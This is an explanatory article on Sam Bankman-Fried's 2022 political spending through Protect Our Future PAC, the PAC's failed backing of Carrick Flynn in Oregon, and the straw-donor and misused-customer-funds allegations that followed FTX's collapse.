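# Sam Bankman-Fried's political spending: Protect Our Future PAC and the Carrick Flynn campaign

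## Who paid for Protect Our Future, and what it said it was for

Protect Our Future is a US political committee that spent $24.2 million on Democratic primaries for the House of Representatives in 2022. Nearly all of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a 30-year-old cryptocurrency billionaire, and it said it aimed to elect people who would work to prevent pandemics. Almost half of the spending went into one Oregon district, where the committee's candidate, first-time politician Carrick Flynn, lost. Six months later Bankman-Fried's business collapsed, and prosecutors later alleged that he had used his customers' money for political donations.

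Bankman-Fried's business looked secure at the start of 2022. From the Bahamas, he ran FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. He had earlier founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. FTX was worth more than $30 billion at its peak, according to Fortune (2022). FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022) put his fortune at about $21 billion.

Bankman-Fried said that he had made his money to give it away. He was the best-known adherent of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of its members "earn to give", seeking high incomes so that they can donate more. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (Dirk VanderHart, 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried had briefly worked for the Center for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations,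 and that preventing new pandemics was a high priority for him and like-minded donors. He had already given $5.2 million in support of Joe Biden in 2020.

### The rules on campaign money

In 2022, US federal law let one person give a candidate's campaign up to $2,900 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately. The law does not cap independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate's campaign. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A very rich donor can therefore spend far more through super PACs than by giving to campaigns. The Portland newspaper Willamette Week found that by mid-May 2022 Bankman-Fried had put $15 million into two super PACs and about $24,000 into everything else, including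 candidates' campaigns.

Protect Our Future was, strictly, a hybrid PAC, or "Carey committee". A hybrid PAC keeps two bank accounts. It uses one to act as a super PAC and may use the other to give money to campaigns, as a traditional political committee does. Protect Our Future received only one gift, of $5,000, into the second account, and its year-end report (2023) recorded no contributions to federal candidates. In practice it operated as a super PAC throughout, and most reporters called it one.

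The law also lets a committee spend long before it names its donors. A committee must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but it names donors only in monthly or quarterly reports. According to the filing calendar in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*, the committee filed its first spending notice on 11 February 2022 and its first list of donors on 15 April. By then Texas had held the first round of a primary in which the committee had spent close to $1 million. Bankman-Fried's largest single gift, $10 million on 14 April, became public in a report of 20 May, three days after the Oregon primary.

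Protect Our Future also sent $896,581 on 1 April to a new committee, Justice Unites Us. The committee reported spending in the Oregon race that month, but Willamette Week explained that it did not have to disclose where the funds came from until after the vote.

The committee's first list of donors named Prime Trust instead of Bankman-Fried, who had sent the money through the Nevada custodian, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don't always win elections*. A spokesperson then identified the people behind the money, and by 20 April the committee had refiled the report with their names.

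Disclosure of this kind is useful only if donors give in their own names, so federal law bans donating in the name of another person, known as a straw donor. Prosecutors later cited this ban in the charges against Bankman-Fried.

### The committee and its donors

The committee grew out of a stalled lobbying effort. Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe led Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group founded in 2020 that pressed Congress to fund pandemic prevention and endorsed candidates. The group did not have to name its donors, but it listed Sam as a major one. Theodore Schleifer of the news site Puck, in a story excerpted by Election Law Blog, described how the brothers regrouped after Senator Joe Manchin blocked a large spending bill. Their group put $12 million into a pandemic-prevention initiative intended for the California ballot, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and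 another donor to EA causes, added $9.5 million. The brothers also decided to try to elect a few members of Congress who would make pandemic prevention their top priority.

Gabe Bankman-Fried gave VanderHart the reasoning behind this second plan. He said of members of Congress that "everyone is supportive but few people champion it." On that view, a pandemic bill needed a member willing to spend years on it more than it needed votes, and the cheapest place to get one was a primary in a district that one party was sure to win. Sam Bankman-Fried had made the financial argument on a podcast, saying that "the amounts spent in primaries are small" and that a donor with an opinion could therefore have an effect.

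Michael Sadowsky, a data scientist and political strategist, became the committee's president. He had worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, so the two organisations shared a funder, a strategist and ties to the same family. The committee's spokesman, Mike Levine, told FactCheck.org that the committee took the advocacy group's endorsements "into account" and then put its resources where they would most improve the chances of its "champions". He did not say what criteria either organisation used to decide who was a champion.

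The Democratic pollster David Shor told HuffPost that he had known the brothers before they were rich and that they "really were genuinely obsessed with preventing pandemics." Shor was not neutral, since he was backing Flynn and Sadowsky had once worked for him, but his account fits the timing, because the advocacy group came two years before the election spending.

On the money, the published figures need a correction. FactCheck.org reported that the committee had raised $28 million by 30 June 2022, $23 million of it from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. That leaves $4 million without a donor. The committee's own filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees federal campaign finance, account for it:

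- In Protect Our Future PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022) for the first quarter, Bankman-Fried gave $9 million on 4 February and $4 million on 15 March. Singh gave his $1 million on 4 February, the same day as Bankman-Fried's first gift.
- In the report for April, Bankman-Fried gave $10 million on 14 April.
- In the report for June, he gave another $4 million on 13 June, which FactCheck.org's figure omits.

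His total was therefore $27 million, out of receipts of $28.19 million. Hardly any of the remainder came from outside FTX. Refunds from suppliers made up about $123,000. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control organisation, provided polling worth $55,500, and one other individual gave $10,000 in all. Nobody else appears. Whatever public support pandemic prevention had, this committee did not draw its money from it; it had one donor, and a second who worked for him. (Those are the names in the filings. Prosecutors later disputed whose money it had been.)

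*Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, identified a similar but smaller committee called Opportunity for Tomorrow, whose only donor was Bankman-Fried. It had the same registered address and treasurer as Protect Our Future and supported four candidates.

### The races outside Oregon

The committee spent $11.4 million of the $24.2 million in Oregon. It spent the rest, about $12.9 million, on 17 House candidates, all Democrats in primaries. FactCheck.org noted that by late July only two groups in the country had spent more on independent expenditures. The table shows the eight largest totals outside Oregon, calculated from the individual expenditures listed in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*.

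| Candidate | District | Kind of contest | Spent in support | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy McBath | Georgia 7th | Two sitting members in one redrawn district | $1.92 million | Won |
| Jasmine Crockett | Texas 30th | Open seat | $1.45 million | Won in a runoff |
| Adam Hollier | Michigan 13th | Open seat | $1.06 million | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4th | Open seat | $1.04 million | Won |
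| Shontel Brown | Ohio 11th | Incumbent facing a rematch | $1.01 million | Won |
| Robert Garcia | California 42nd | Open seat | $1.00 million | Won |
| Morgan McGarvey | Kentucky 3rd | Open seat | $0.97 million | Won |
| Maxwell Frost | Florida 10th | Open seat | $0.96 million | Won |

The remaining nine received between about $200,000 and $710,000 each. Of the 17, only Hollier and Joshua Lafazan, a county legislator on Long Island, lost their primaries.

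The committee's candidates won 15 of 17 races, but this is weak evidence that its spending worked, because it tended to back people who were already well placed. When Willamette Week reviewed the committee's list in May, every candidate except Flynn had a legislative record. Crockett had the support of the retiring incumbent and of Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. McGarvey led the Democrats in his state senate and had raised more than his rivals. Brown already held the seat.

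*Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics* questions whether this pattern fit the stated aim. The post lists 27 endorsed candidates, nine of whom got no independent spending, and asks why a group that wanted Biden's pandemic plan to pass would spend only on contests between Democrats, when defeating Republicans in November would have been a surer way to help. It also suggests a cryptocurrency motive and reports that Sadowsky and Levine did not reply to a message about it. The brothers' partial answer to the question about primaries was that they wanted champions more than a majority. That answer fits Flynn, who had worked on pandemic policy and said it was his first priority, but it fits the rest of the list less well. A sitting congresswoman who already has a record and a following may welcome $1.9 million, but the money would not obviously give her expertise in disease surveillance.

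Levine said in July that the committee had "no current plans" to spend in the general election, and it made its last independent expenditure on 19 August.

### What he pledged and what he gave

Protect Our Future had pledged to spend $10 million on the 2022 elections, according to Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*, published in April 2022. Bankman-Fried alone had already given it $13 million by mid-March, and it ended up spending well over twice the pledge. In July, Levine told FactCheck.org that there was no fundraising target.

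In late May Bankman-Fried said on a Pushkin Industries podcast that he might spend between $100 million and $1 billion on federal races in 2024. Willamette Week pointed out that $1 billion would have been a record for one donor in one election cycle. By October he had backed away from the remark, and FTX failed in November.

His recorded giving shows how far either figure was from anything he had done. OpenSecrets' *Bankman-Fried, Sam*, a list compiled from FEC data by a group that tracks money in politics, has him giving about $31.5 million to outside groups between August 2021 and the end of April 2022. Besides the $23 million that Protect Our Future had received by then, he gave:

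- $6 million to House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats
- $2 million to GMI PAC, which openly promoted policies favourable to cryptocurrency
- $500,000 to Senate Majority PAC.

Bankman-Fried made the GMI gift in January, before he had given Protect Our Future anything, so his political giving was never only about pandemics. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported in Fortune that he gave Democrats nearly $40 million in the 2021–22 cycle, second only to the financier George Soros, who gave about $128 million. His range for 2024 was two and a half to 25 times that $40 million. Protect Our Future still exists, with about $350,000 in the bank and no receipts so far in the 2026 cycle, according to ProPublica.

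After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried claimed that he had given just as much to Republicans through "dark money" groups, which may spend on politics without naming their donors. His disclosed donations were far from evenly split between the parties. He gave some money to Republican causes under his own name, such as $105,000 to the Alabama Conservatives Fund, but the large Republican donor at FTX was another executive, Ryan Salame. The Intercept (2022) reported that Salame had put $12 million into a committee that worked only to elect Republicans. Those gifts were public and in Salame's name, so they cannot be the hidden ones Bankman-Fried meant.

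FEC records cannot show whether Bankman-Fried gave Republicans as much as he gave Democrats, because the groups in question do not report their donors there. Two internal company totals provide indirect evidence. Leo Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars*, reported that FTX's lawyers had counted $93 million in political donations by its companies, and that prosecutors had described an internal Alameda spreadsheet listing more than $100 million. If those totals include the roughly $40 million that Bankman-Fried gave Democrats on the record, they leave between $50 million and $60 million, enough for an equal sum to Republicans. But that remainder would also have to cover gifts that other executives made in their own names, some of which went to Democrats and liberal groups. The totals are therefore consistent with his claim but do not confirm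 it.

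## The Oregon primary: what the money bought and why Flynn lost

Protect Our Future spent almost half its money on the race of Carrick Flynn, a 35-year-old who had never run for office. He grew up poor in Vernonia, a small town in north-west Oregon, where a flood in 1996 left his family homeless for several months. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and later earned a law degree at Yale. *Oregon's new Congressional district draws a big field of candidates* (Stites, 2022) reported that he worked abroad for several years, researched artificial intelligence at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and then joined a security research centre at Georgetown University, where he turned to pandemic prevention full time. He also co-founded GovAI, a group that studies how to govern AI, according to *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a post on the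 Effective Altruism Forum. He moved back to Oregon in 2020.

Flynn ran mainly on his pandemic work. He had helped write part of the Biden administration's pandemic prevention plan, and he told Stites he was running because the plan had stalled in Congress. Part of the plan would have paid for tests that detect when a patient's illness matches no recognised disease, so that governments could respond sooner. Flynn also promised high-tech and green jobs and better access to health care.

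Oregon gained a sixth congressional district after the 2020 census, which ran from Portland's south-western suburbs through farmland to Salem, the state capital. Registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans there by about 26,000, so the Democratic nominee was likely to win in November. Unaffiliated voters could not vote in the primary. With nine candidates and no runoff, someone might win with a quarter of the vote.

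Flynn's strongest rival was Andrea Salinas, a state representative who had worked for three members of Congress and had the support of major unions and environmental groups. The field also included:

- Teresa Alonso Leon, another state representative
- Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner
- Kathleen Harder, a doctor in Salem
- Matt West, an engineer at Intel
- Cody Reynolds, an army veteran and cryptocurrency investor who put $2 million into his own campaign.

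### What the committees spent

By the end of February, Protect Our Future had reported spending $1,369,519 to support Flynn, most of it on digital advertising, according to Monahan's *Super PAC Spending on Oregon's New Congressional District Up to $1.37 Million*. The total was nearly $5 million by 11 April and more than $7 million two weeks later. VanderHart noted that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending at that point. By 11 May the total had passed $10 million.

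Michigan Public (2022) incorrectly described that last sum as a donation to Flynn's campaign. The committee spent the money on its own advertising, and Flynn's campaign had spent only about $300,000 by 27 April, less than Salinas's. In March, West asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate whether Flynn had coordinated with the committee, according to The Hill's *Democrats rebel against leadership super PAC in expensive Oregon primary*. Flynn denied it.

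Some of the money paid for canvassers. Jaquiss's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* reported a single payment of $847,000 for canvassing on 5 April, the same amount that Justice Unites Us reported spending on Flynn. Justice Unites Us said that it existed to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but its only independent expenditure by late May was for Flynn, who is white. All its money came from Protect Our Future, though its first report named the health care group Protect Our Care as the donor. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*, Protect Our Care told the newspaper that it knew nothing about the donation. The newspaper then contacted Justice Unites Us, which corrected its report and called the mistake a "typo".

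| Committee | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | For Flynn | About $10.5 million |
| Protect Our Future | Against Salinas | About $940,000 |
| Justice Unites Us | For Flynn | $846,000 |
| House Majority PAC | For Flynn | About $1 million |
| **Total** | | **About $13.3 million** |

Some of this money is easy to count twice. The $11.4 million that most reports give for Protect Our Future already includes the advertising against Salinas, as Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire* pointed out. The committee's transfer to Justice Unites Us paid for that group's canvassing, so a total should include either the transfer or the canvassing, but not both.

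### The result

Salinas beat Flynn by two to one. The state's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022) lists 26,101 votes for her, or 36.8%, and 13,052 for Flynn, or 18.4%. Reynolds came third with 11.2%. Flynn conceded on election night and offered to knock on doors for Salinas, who won the seat in November.

Outside groups spent about $1,020 for every vote Flynn received. Salinas had about $1.6 million of outside support, or $61 a vote.

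### House Majority PAC and the protest

House Majority PAC, the super PAC close to then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, usually spends against Republicans. On 11 April it emerged that the group had bought nearly $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Six of his eight rivals responded the same day with a joint statement that the group "should not be spending resources to divide Democrats." Five of them held a press conference the next day, and the sixth, Alonso Leon, supported the statement but did not attend, according to the East Oregonian's *Democratic rivals say Oregon's new congressional district is not for sale* (2022). Harder called Flynn a "phantom candidate" whom nobody saw in the district. Oregon senator Jeff Merkley had endorsed no one but told his followers that the intervention was "flat-out wrong", Axios reported.

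The group's spokesman, C.J. Warnke, told HuffPost that it was doing whatever it took to keep a Democratic majority and that supporting Flynn was a step towards that. This explanation is hard to believe, because Democrats already had the advantage in the district and Flynn had never run for office, while several of his rivals had won elections. West's campaign manager, Robin Logsdon, suspected a bargain with Bankman-Fried. He said he did not know what the two sides had exchanged but could speculate "that promises have been made" (VanderHart, 2022, *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite*).

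Bankman-Fried gave House Majority PAC $6 million on 4 April, a week before its support for Flynn became public. Willamette Week's *Nancy Pelosi's House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire* (2022) reported that this was most of the $9.8 million the group raised that month. The group disclosed the gift only after the primary, so voters did not know about it when they cast their ballots.

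The gift makes Logsdon's suspicion much more plausible, and it explains the choice of Flynn better than Warnke did. But the evidence is still circumstantial. The gift and the group's support for Flynn came a week apart, which does not establish that Bankman-Fried asked for help or that the group would have stayed out of the race without his money.

### Did Flynn's backers provoke the spending for Salinas?

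Salinas's main outside support came from BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. BOLD PAC condemned House Majority PAC on 11 April and two weeks later announced $1 million of advertising for her. It eventually spent $1.4 million, its largest independent campaign for a single candidate.

Two commenters on the Forum post disagreed about why Flynn lost. The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky in his opponent. He argued that Salinas was the only good prospect that year for adding a Hispanic Democrat to the House, so BOLD PAC had a stake in her race whoever she ran against. Flynn's money might have been enough, he thought, against a white state legislator without such an ally. The other commenter, _pk, replied that BOLD PAC seemed to be responding to House Majority PAC, since House Majority PAC made its first expenditure on 12 April and BOLD PAC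 made its first on 21 April.

The reporting supports what _pk says about the money. In The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022), Ruben Gallego, who chaired BOLD PAC, said House Majority PAC had "overplayed their hand in thinking that we wouldn't respond." The law kept Gallego out of decisions on independent spending. BOLD PAC did not always fight the party's leaders. In 2020 it chose not to make a national case for a Latina candidate in San Diego when the party establishment preferred her opponent.

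Yglesias was right, however, that BOLD PAC had recruited Salinas, helped her to hire staff and endorsed her before House Majority PAC stepped in. Flynn would have faced a well-organised opponent in any case. But his backers probably brought the $1.4 million, or at least the size of it, on themselves.

### The advertisement against Salinas

In the last days of the race, Protect Our Future ran ads against Salinas, the only candidate it spent money to oppose in the 2022 elections. It had reported spending $813,000 against her by 13 May, and the total reached about $940,000. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* quoted a Facebook version of the ad that called her "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices." Her campaign manager replied that she had never advocated for any pharmaceutical company and had helped pass a law aimed at lowering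 drug prices.

A reader of the Forum found one of the advertisements and tried to trace the four sources it appeared to cite:

- The first reported that Salinas had worked for a chemical manufacturers' trade association for a year in the 1990s.
- The second, cited on a slide that called her a "Drug Company Lobbyist", described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions and other left-leaning groups in about 2013 and 2014.
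- The third reported that insurers' drug costs had risen by 23% between 2013 and 2014, and did not mention Salinas.
- The fourth was a list of everyone who had given to her campaigns. The advertisement did not name the company that she had supposedly lobbied for.

The reader then looked for a better basis for the charge and found that the closest match was Express Scripts, one of Salinas's 11 lobbying clients in 2014, which gave her campaign $250 in 2018. Express Scripts manages prescription benefits for insurers and employers, and does not manufacture drugs. If the committee meant Express Scripts, the Facebook wording and her campaign's denial were both arguably true. "Drug Company Lobbyist" did not fairly describe her career, and the source on the slide did not support it. The reader judged the advertisement "very misleading", and another commenter, who had at first thought the criticism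 overblown, came to agree.

A local Democratic organiser, commenting on the same post, added that the attack worked against the committee's own purpose because it weakened the person most likely to hold the seat, whose vote any pandemic bill would then need, and encouraged voters to think of government as corrupt.

It also came late. Oregonians vote by post, and many had already returned their ballots.

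### Why Flynn lost

Two polls show how the race moved, though rival campaigns paid for both and chose what to release. A GQR poll for West surveyed 400 likely voters on 21–25 March. Flynn led with 18%, while Salinas, West and Reynolds had 6% each and 37% were undecided, according to Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022). A Public Policy Polling poll for Salinas surveyed 591 Democrats in early May. Salinas led Flynn by 18% to 14%, and by 39% to 23% among people who had already voted, MacKenzie reported in *Will candidate Carrick Flynn's $8M do the trick?*.

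Flynn had 18% in March and 18% on election day, with no visible gain from the more than half of the $13.3 million that came after the first poll. Salinas rose from 6% to 37%. Sampling error of four or five points could hide a small change in Flynn's support, but it cannot explain her rise. The early advertising probably made an unknown candidate the best-known name in the race, as its buyers wanted. After that, voters who made up their minds mostly chose someone else. The later spending may have kept his share from falling.

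GQR's March survey also suggested that Salinas and West could each overtake Flynn if voters heard their life stories. West published the survey to attract donors, so he had a reason to present it favourably. But Salinas, the one of the two who got the advertising, did overtake Flynn. When CHC BOLD PAC (2022) announced its purchase, it said the first advertisement would focus on her biography and record. Her father was a Mexican immigrant who had served in Vietnam, and she had helped to pass laws on paid leave and reproductive health. Her success, with only about an eighth of the spending on Flynn's side, is the best evidence that his lead had depended on voters not yet knowing the alternatives.

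The county results are consistent with this. Flynn won between 17% and 20% of the vote in each of the district's five counties. Salinas's share ranged from 29% in Marion County, around Salem, to 48% in the district's part of Clackamas County, close to the area she represented in the state legislature. She had a local base, while Flynn's support was evenly spread, as one would expect if voters knew him mainly from television.

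Flynn's lack of local support was also clear from his donations. The Democratic organiser counted fewer than ten contributions to him from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 to Salinas. Where the candidates lived seems to have mattered less. Salinas and Smith both lived outside the district, and Flynn had grown up in the state. But Salinas had more than 80 endorsements, including from the governor and unions that could get their members to vote, while Flynn had spent most of his working life elsewhere.

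The organiser thought Flynn's record was the deeper problem, because voters could not tell what he had done. According to his website, he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs", and people asked her how, and with whom. This is one person's account, and she preferred Salinas. The success of the committee's more experienced candidates elsewhere gives it some support, though the comparison cannot isolate the effect of experience.

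The evidence is mixed on whether Flynn lost because of the cryptocurrency connection, the explanation that opponents and reporters stressed most. Salinas was raising money by complaining about the spending as early as February. Flynn said he had no background or interest in cryptocurrency, and his campaign manager, Avital Balwit, said the committee had chosen him for his pandemic work. When someone online pictured him as a "Manchurian candidate", a politician under another man's control, he said on a podcast that he found it hilarious. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* counts the association as a serious liability, but also notes that opponents made the same charge against other candidates Bankman-Fried supported, mostly without success. Those candidates had each received less than $2 million from the committee, so Oregon voters may have been reacting to the scale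 of the spending. However, Reynolds, who had worked for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid for his own campaign, came third. No poll measured how many people voted against Flynn because of where his support came from.

Flynn's own record and remarks also drew criticism. Rivals pointed out that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, a period when he had often lived abroad. Environmental groups and the state's farmworkers' union criticised him in a joint letter for a flippant remark about protecting the northern spotted owl, an endangered bird that environmentalists and loggers had long fought over. He had also spoken sympathetically of Timber Unity, a group that had helped to defeat a state climate bill. These stories may have put off undecided voters, but his steady share of the vote suggests they did not drive away many of the supporters he had in March.

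The same applies to the volume of advertising. The organiser recalled seeing three advertisements for Flynn in one hour of television, and some voters wrote online that the constant flyers had turned them against him, though annoyed people are more likely to post than others. If the advertising did repel voters, they were mainly people who had not yet chosen a candidate, whom Flynn most needed to persuade.

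## Straw donors and customers' money: the charges and what became of them

FTX failed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money through Alameda, his trading firm, and spending part of it on politics.

### How the money moved

Prosecutors described the political scheme most fully in February 2023, in the Southern District of New York's *Superseding Indictment* (2023). They alleged four steps:

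1. **Customers' money reached Alameda.** Many banks would not open an account for FTX, so it told customers to wire their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. One belonged to North Dimension, a shell company whose application told the bank that the account was for trading. On Bankman-Fried's orders, colleagues also changed FTX's software so that Alameda could run a negative balance and withdraw money that belonged to customers.
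2. **Alameda paid the executives.** It wired money to the personal bank accounts of Bankman-Fried, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, and recorded many of the payments as "loans" or "expenses". These loans had no set interest, no collateral and no evidence of repayment. Alameda generally tracked its loans to executives, but it left these off the list.
3. **The executives gave the money away.** They quickly sent it on to campaigns and committees in their own names. Singh was the donor for Democrats and liberal groups, and Salame for Republicans.
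4. **The recipients reported the wrong donor.** Campaigns and committees told the FEC that the money came from the executives, so Alameda did not appear in the public record.

From March 2022 the group arranged donations in a Signal chat called "Donation Processing", where messages were deleted automatically. Shortly before the November elections, an employee was told to send $107,000 from Bankman-Fried to the New York State Democratic Committee. Bankman-Fried then asked the employee to make the contribution from Singh instead. Singh later testified that his role "was to click a button", NHJournal reported.

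Singh began to worry about the supposed loans once FTX began to fail, because on paper he owed the money. He told Bankman-Fried that "maybe 80m" of donations, personal spending and other payments had gone through his bank account. He proposed a backdated sale of cryptocurrency to cancel the debt, but FTX collapsed before they completed it.

### The advertisements for Becca Balint

The best-documented example comes from Vermont, where Becca Balint, the leader of the state senate, was running against Lieutenant Governor Molly Gray in a Democratic primary for the US House. Both candidates had met representatives of Guarding Against Pandemics, Gabe Bankman-Fried's advocacy group. The group endorsed Balint.

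Protect Our Future wanted to help Balint, but Gray had got her to agree at a debate to reject outside spending. Advertising by a super PAC known to be Bankman-Fried's would therefore have embarrassed her. Michael Sadowsky, the committee's president, found another way to support her. VTDigger's *To get on her good side* (2023) describes the text messages about it that prosecutors revealed at the trial. On 5 July 2022 Singh asked Sadowsky about a proposed gift to the LGBTQ Victory Fund, which supports gay and transgender candidates. Sadowsky replied that it was "a passthrough to run ads" for Balint, who is gay.

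Singh was reluctant to put his name to the gift. Sadowsky told him that being the "center left face of our spending" would mean giving to many such causes "for transactional purposes". Two days later, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, Singh gave the fund's super PAC $1.1 million. The super PAC, which had held only $153,000 at the end of June, spent $991,911 on advertising for Balint. She won on 9 August, before voters learned who had paid for the advertising.

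The disguise also affected the argument between the candidates. When Gray criticised the outside spending, Balint's campaign manager said Gray was "very close to saying" she did not want "a gay agenda". The messages show that the money had nothing to do with gay rights. Balint's campaign has said she did not know the people in the exchange and had not asked for donations. Prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing. The Victory Fund said in 2022 that it chose its candidates independently of its donors.

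### Which laws the donations may have broken

Accounts of the case often conflate three wrongs: giving in another person's name, breaking the rules on direct contributions, and spending stolen money. These wrongs apply differently to a campaign and to a super PAC.

| Wrong | Gift to a candidate's campaign | Gift to a super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in another person's name | Illegal | Illegal |
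| Exceeding the limit, or giving a corporation's money | Illegal | Legal |
| Spending stolen money | Illegal | Illegal |

The February indictment followed these distinctions. Its allegation about false names covered gifts to candidates, joint fundraising committees and independent expenditure committees, which include super PACs. Its allegation about corporate money left out independent expenditure committees, because they may accept such money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information* against Salame made the same distinction.

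Each straw donor allowed another $2,900 in direct contributions to a candidate. Prosecutors counted dozens of cases in which Bankman-Fried used straw donors to give more money to candidates he had already supported. The limits did not apply to Singh's $1.1 million gift to the Victory Fund, and Alameda could have given that money openly. The gift was still illegal under election law if Singh was standing in for someone else.

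The same test applies to Protect Our Future. Bankman-Fried could lawfully give it $27 million, and so could Alameda. Singh's $1 million would have broken the law if the money was really Alameda's or Bankman-Fried's. Bankman-Fried's own gifts are a harder case because the committee eventually reported him, correctly, as the donor. A prosecutor would have had to argue that Alameda was the true donor and that its "loans" to him weren't real. No court has ruled on the point. If the money came from FTX's customers, however, he had no right to spend it on anything, even though the committee could accept unlimited sums.

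### Why no jury decided the campaign-finance charge

The U.S. Department of Justice's *FTX Founder Indicted for Fraud, Money Laundering, and Campaign Finance Offenses*, issued the day after Bankman-Fried's arrest in the Bahamas in December 2022, lists a campaign-finance count among the eight initial charges. It carried up to five years in prison. The February 2023 indictment alleged more than 300 unlawful contributions.

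Extradition rules kept the campaign finance charge out of Bankman-Fried's trial. A country usually extradites someone for specific offences, and the receiving country may try the person only for those. In May 2023 Bankman-Fried's lawyers pointed out that the Bahamian surrender warrant covered seven of the eight charges and left out campaign finance. On 26 July the Bahamas told prosecutors that it had not extradited him on that count, and they dropped it from the trial, according to Newsday's *Campaign finance charge dropped from case against Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, told the Associated Press that prosecutors could still use the evidence because the donations were part of the alleged fraud.

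They did so within three weeks. The August version of the Southern District of New York's *Superseding Indictment* (2023) had no campaign-finance count, but it alleged that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on political donations, among other things. Prosecutors now also presented the donations as a way to keep the fraud going, since friendly regulation would help FTX continue taking deposits.

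The trial opened in October 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan told jurors that Bankman-Fried was not charged with campaign-finance crimes in that case. On 2 November they found him guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money.

Prosecutors had planned a second trial for March 2024 on the charges they had set aside, but they dropped the plan on 29 December 2023. Blumberg and Benny-Morrison (2023), in *Convicted crypto-fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried won't face a second trial on remaining charges*, reported the prosecutors' reasons, which were that the jury had already heard much of the evidence, Kaplan could consider it at sentencing, and a second trial would delay the outcome. Good Morning America's *Prosecutors say Sam Bankman-Fried will not face a 2nd trial* noted that the decision also ended the campaign-contributions charge. Bankman-Fried has therefore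 been neither convicted nor acquitted of breaking campaign-finance law, though the two straw donors have admitted breaking it.

### Tracing the money

Singh testified for the prosecution under a cooperation agreement, so he had a reason to please the people who had charged him. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts* records him saying that many of the transfers for political donations lacked genuine loan terms. He also said he suspected improper borrowing by June 2022 and understood by September that customers' money was gone. If that is right, he made his February gift to Protect Our Future before he suspected anything about customers' deposits, and his July gift to the Victory Fund afterwards. He would still have known in February if the money was not his own.

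Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, was also cooperating. She testified that the firm took about $14 billion of customers' assets, used them for political donations among other things, and later repaid some, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*.

Paige Owens, a forensic accountant at the FBI, supplied the bank records. Blockworks' *‘This is a joke,’ Judge Kaplan scolds lawyers* reported that she traced seven wires totaling $47 million from Alameda to Bankman-Fried's personal account between January and April 2022. The account was at Prime Trust, the custodian that Protect Our Future had originally named as its donor. crypto.news' *SBF trial day 11* listed Protect Our Future, House Majority PAC and GMI PAC among the committees her analysis identified as recipients.

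The sums fit. In those four months Bankman-Fried gave those three committees $31 million, which the $47 million from Alameda would have covered.

According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Paige Owens*, defence lawyer Christian Everdell objected in cross-examination that the government had selected which transactions to chart. He also objected that Owens had used a "last in, first out" method, which treats the newest money in an account as the first to leave it, and that her analysis could not identify where the incoming money had come from.

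The objection to the method matters when an account holds money from several sources. Suppose an account contains $10 million of a man's own savings, Alameda adds $9 million, and the next day he sends $9 million to a super PAC. The whole gift came from Alameda under "last in, first out", but from his savings under "first in, first out". The bank statement is the same either way, so the choice between them is a convention. The prosecution answered by comparing the dates of selected wires in and out. When money arrives from Alameda and a similar sum leaves soon afterwards, it is reasonable to think that the first transfer was meant to fund the second, whatever else was in the account.

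Everdell's point about origins was stronger. Owens could show that Alameda paid Bankman-Fried and that he paid the committees, but not that Alameda's money came from customers' deposits. The prosecution relied on other witnesses for that, including Ellison and Peter Easton, an accounting professor who had traced customers' funds. The combined testimony makes it very likely that customers' money helped pay for Protect Our Future, but it does not establish that every dollar the PAC spent was stolen, because Alameda mixed customers' deposits with its own assets.

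### How much money, and how much went back

The published totals differ because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $71 million | Donations by FTX executives in federal filings |
| $93 million | Political donations by FTX's companies, as counted by its bankruptcy lawyers |
| Over $100 million | Political contributions on an internal Alameda spreadsheet |
| "Tens of millions" | The 300 or more contributions that prosecutors called unlawful |

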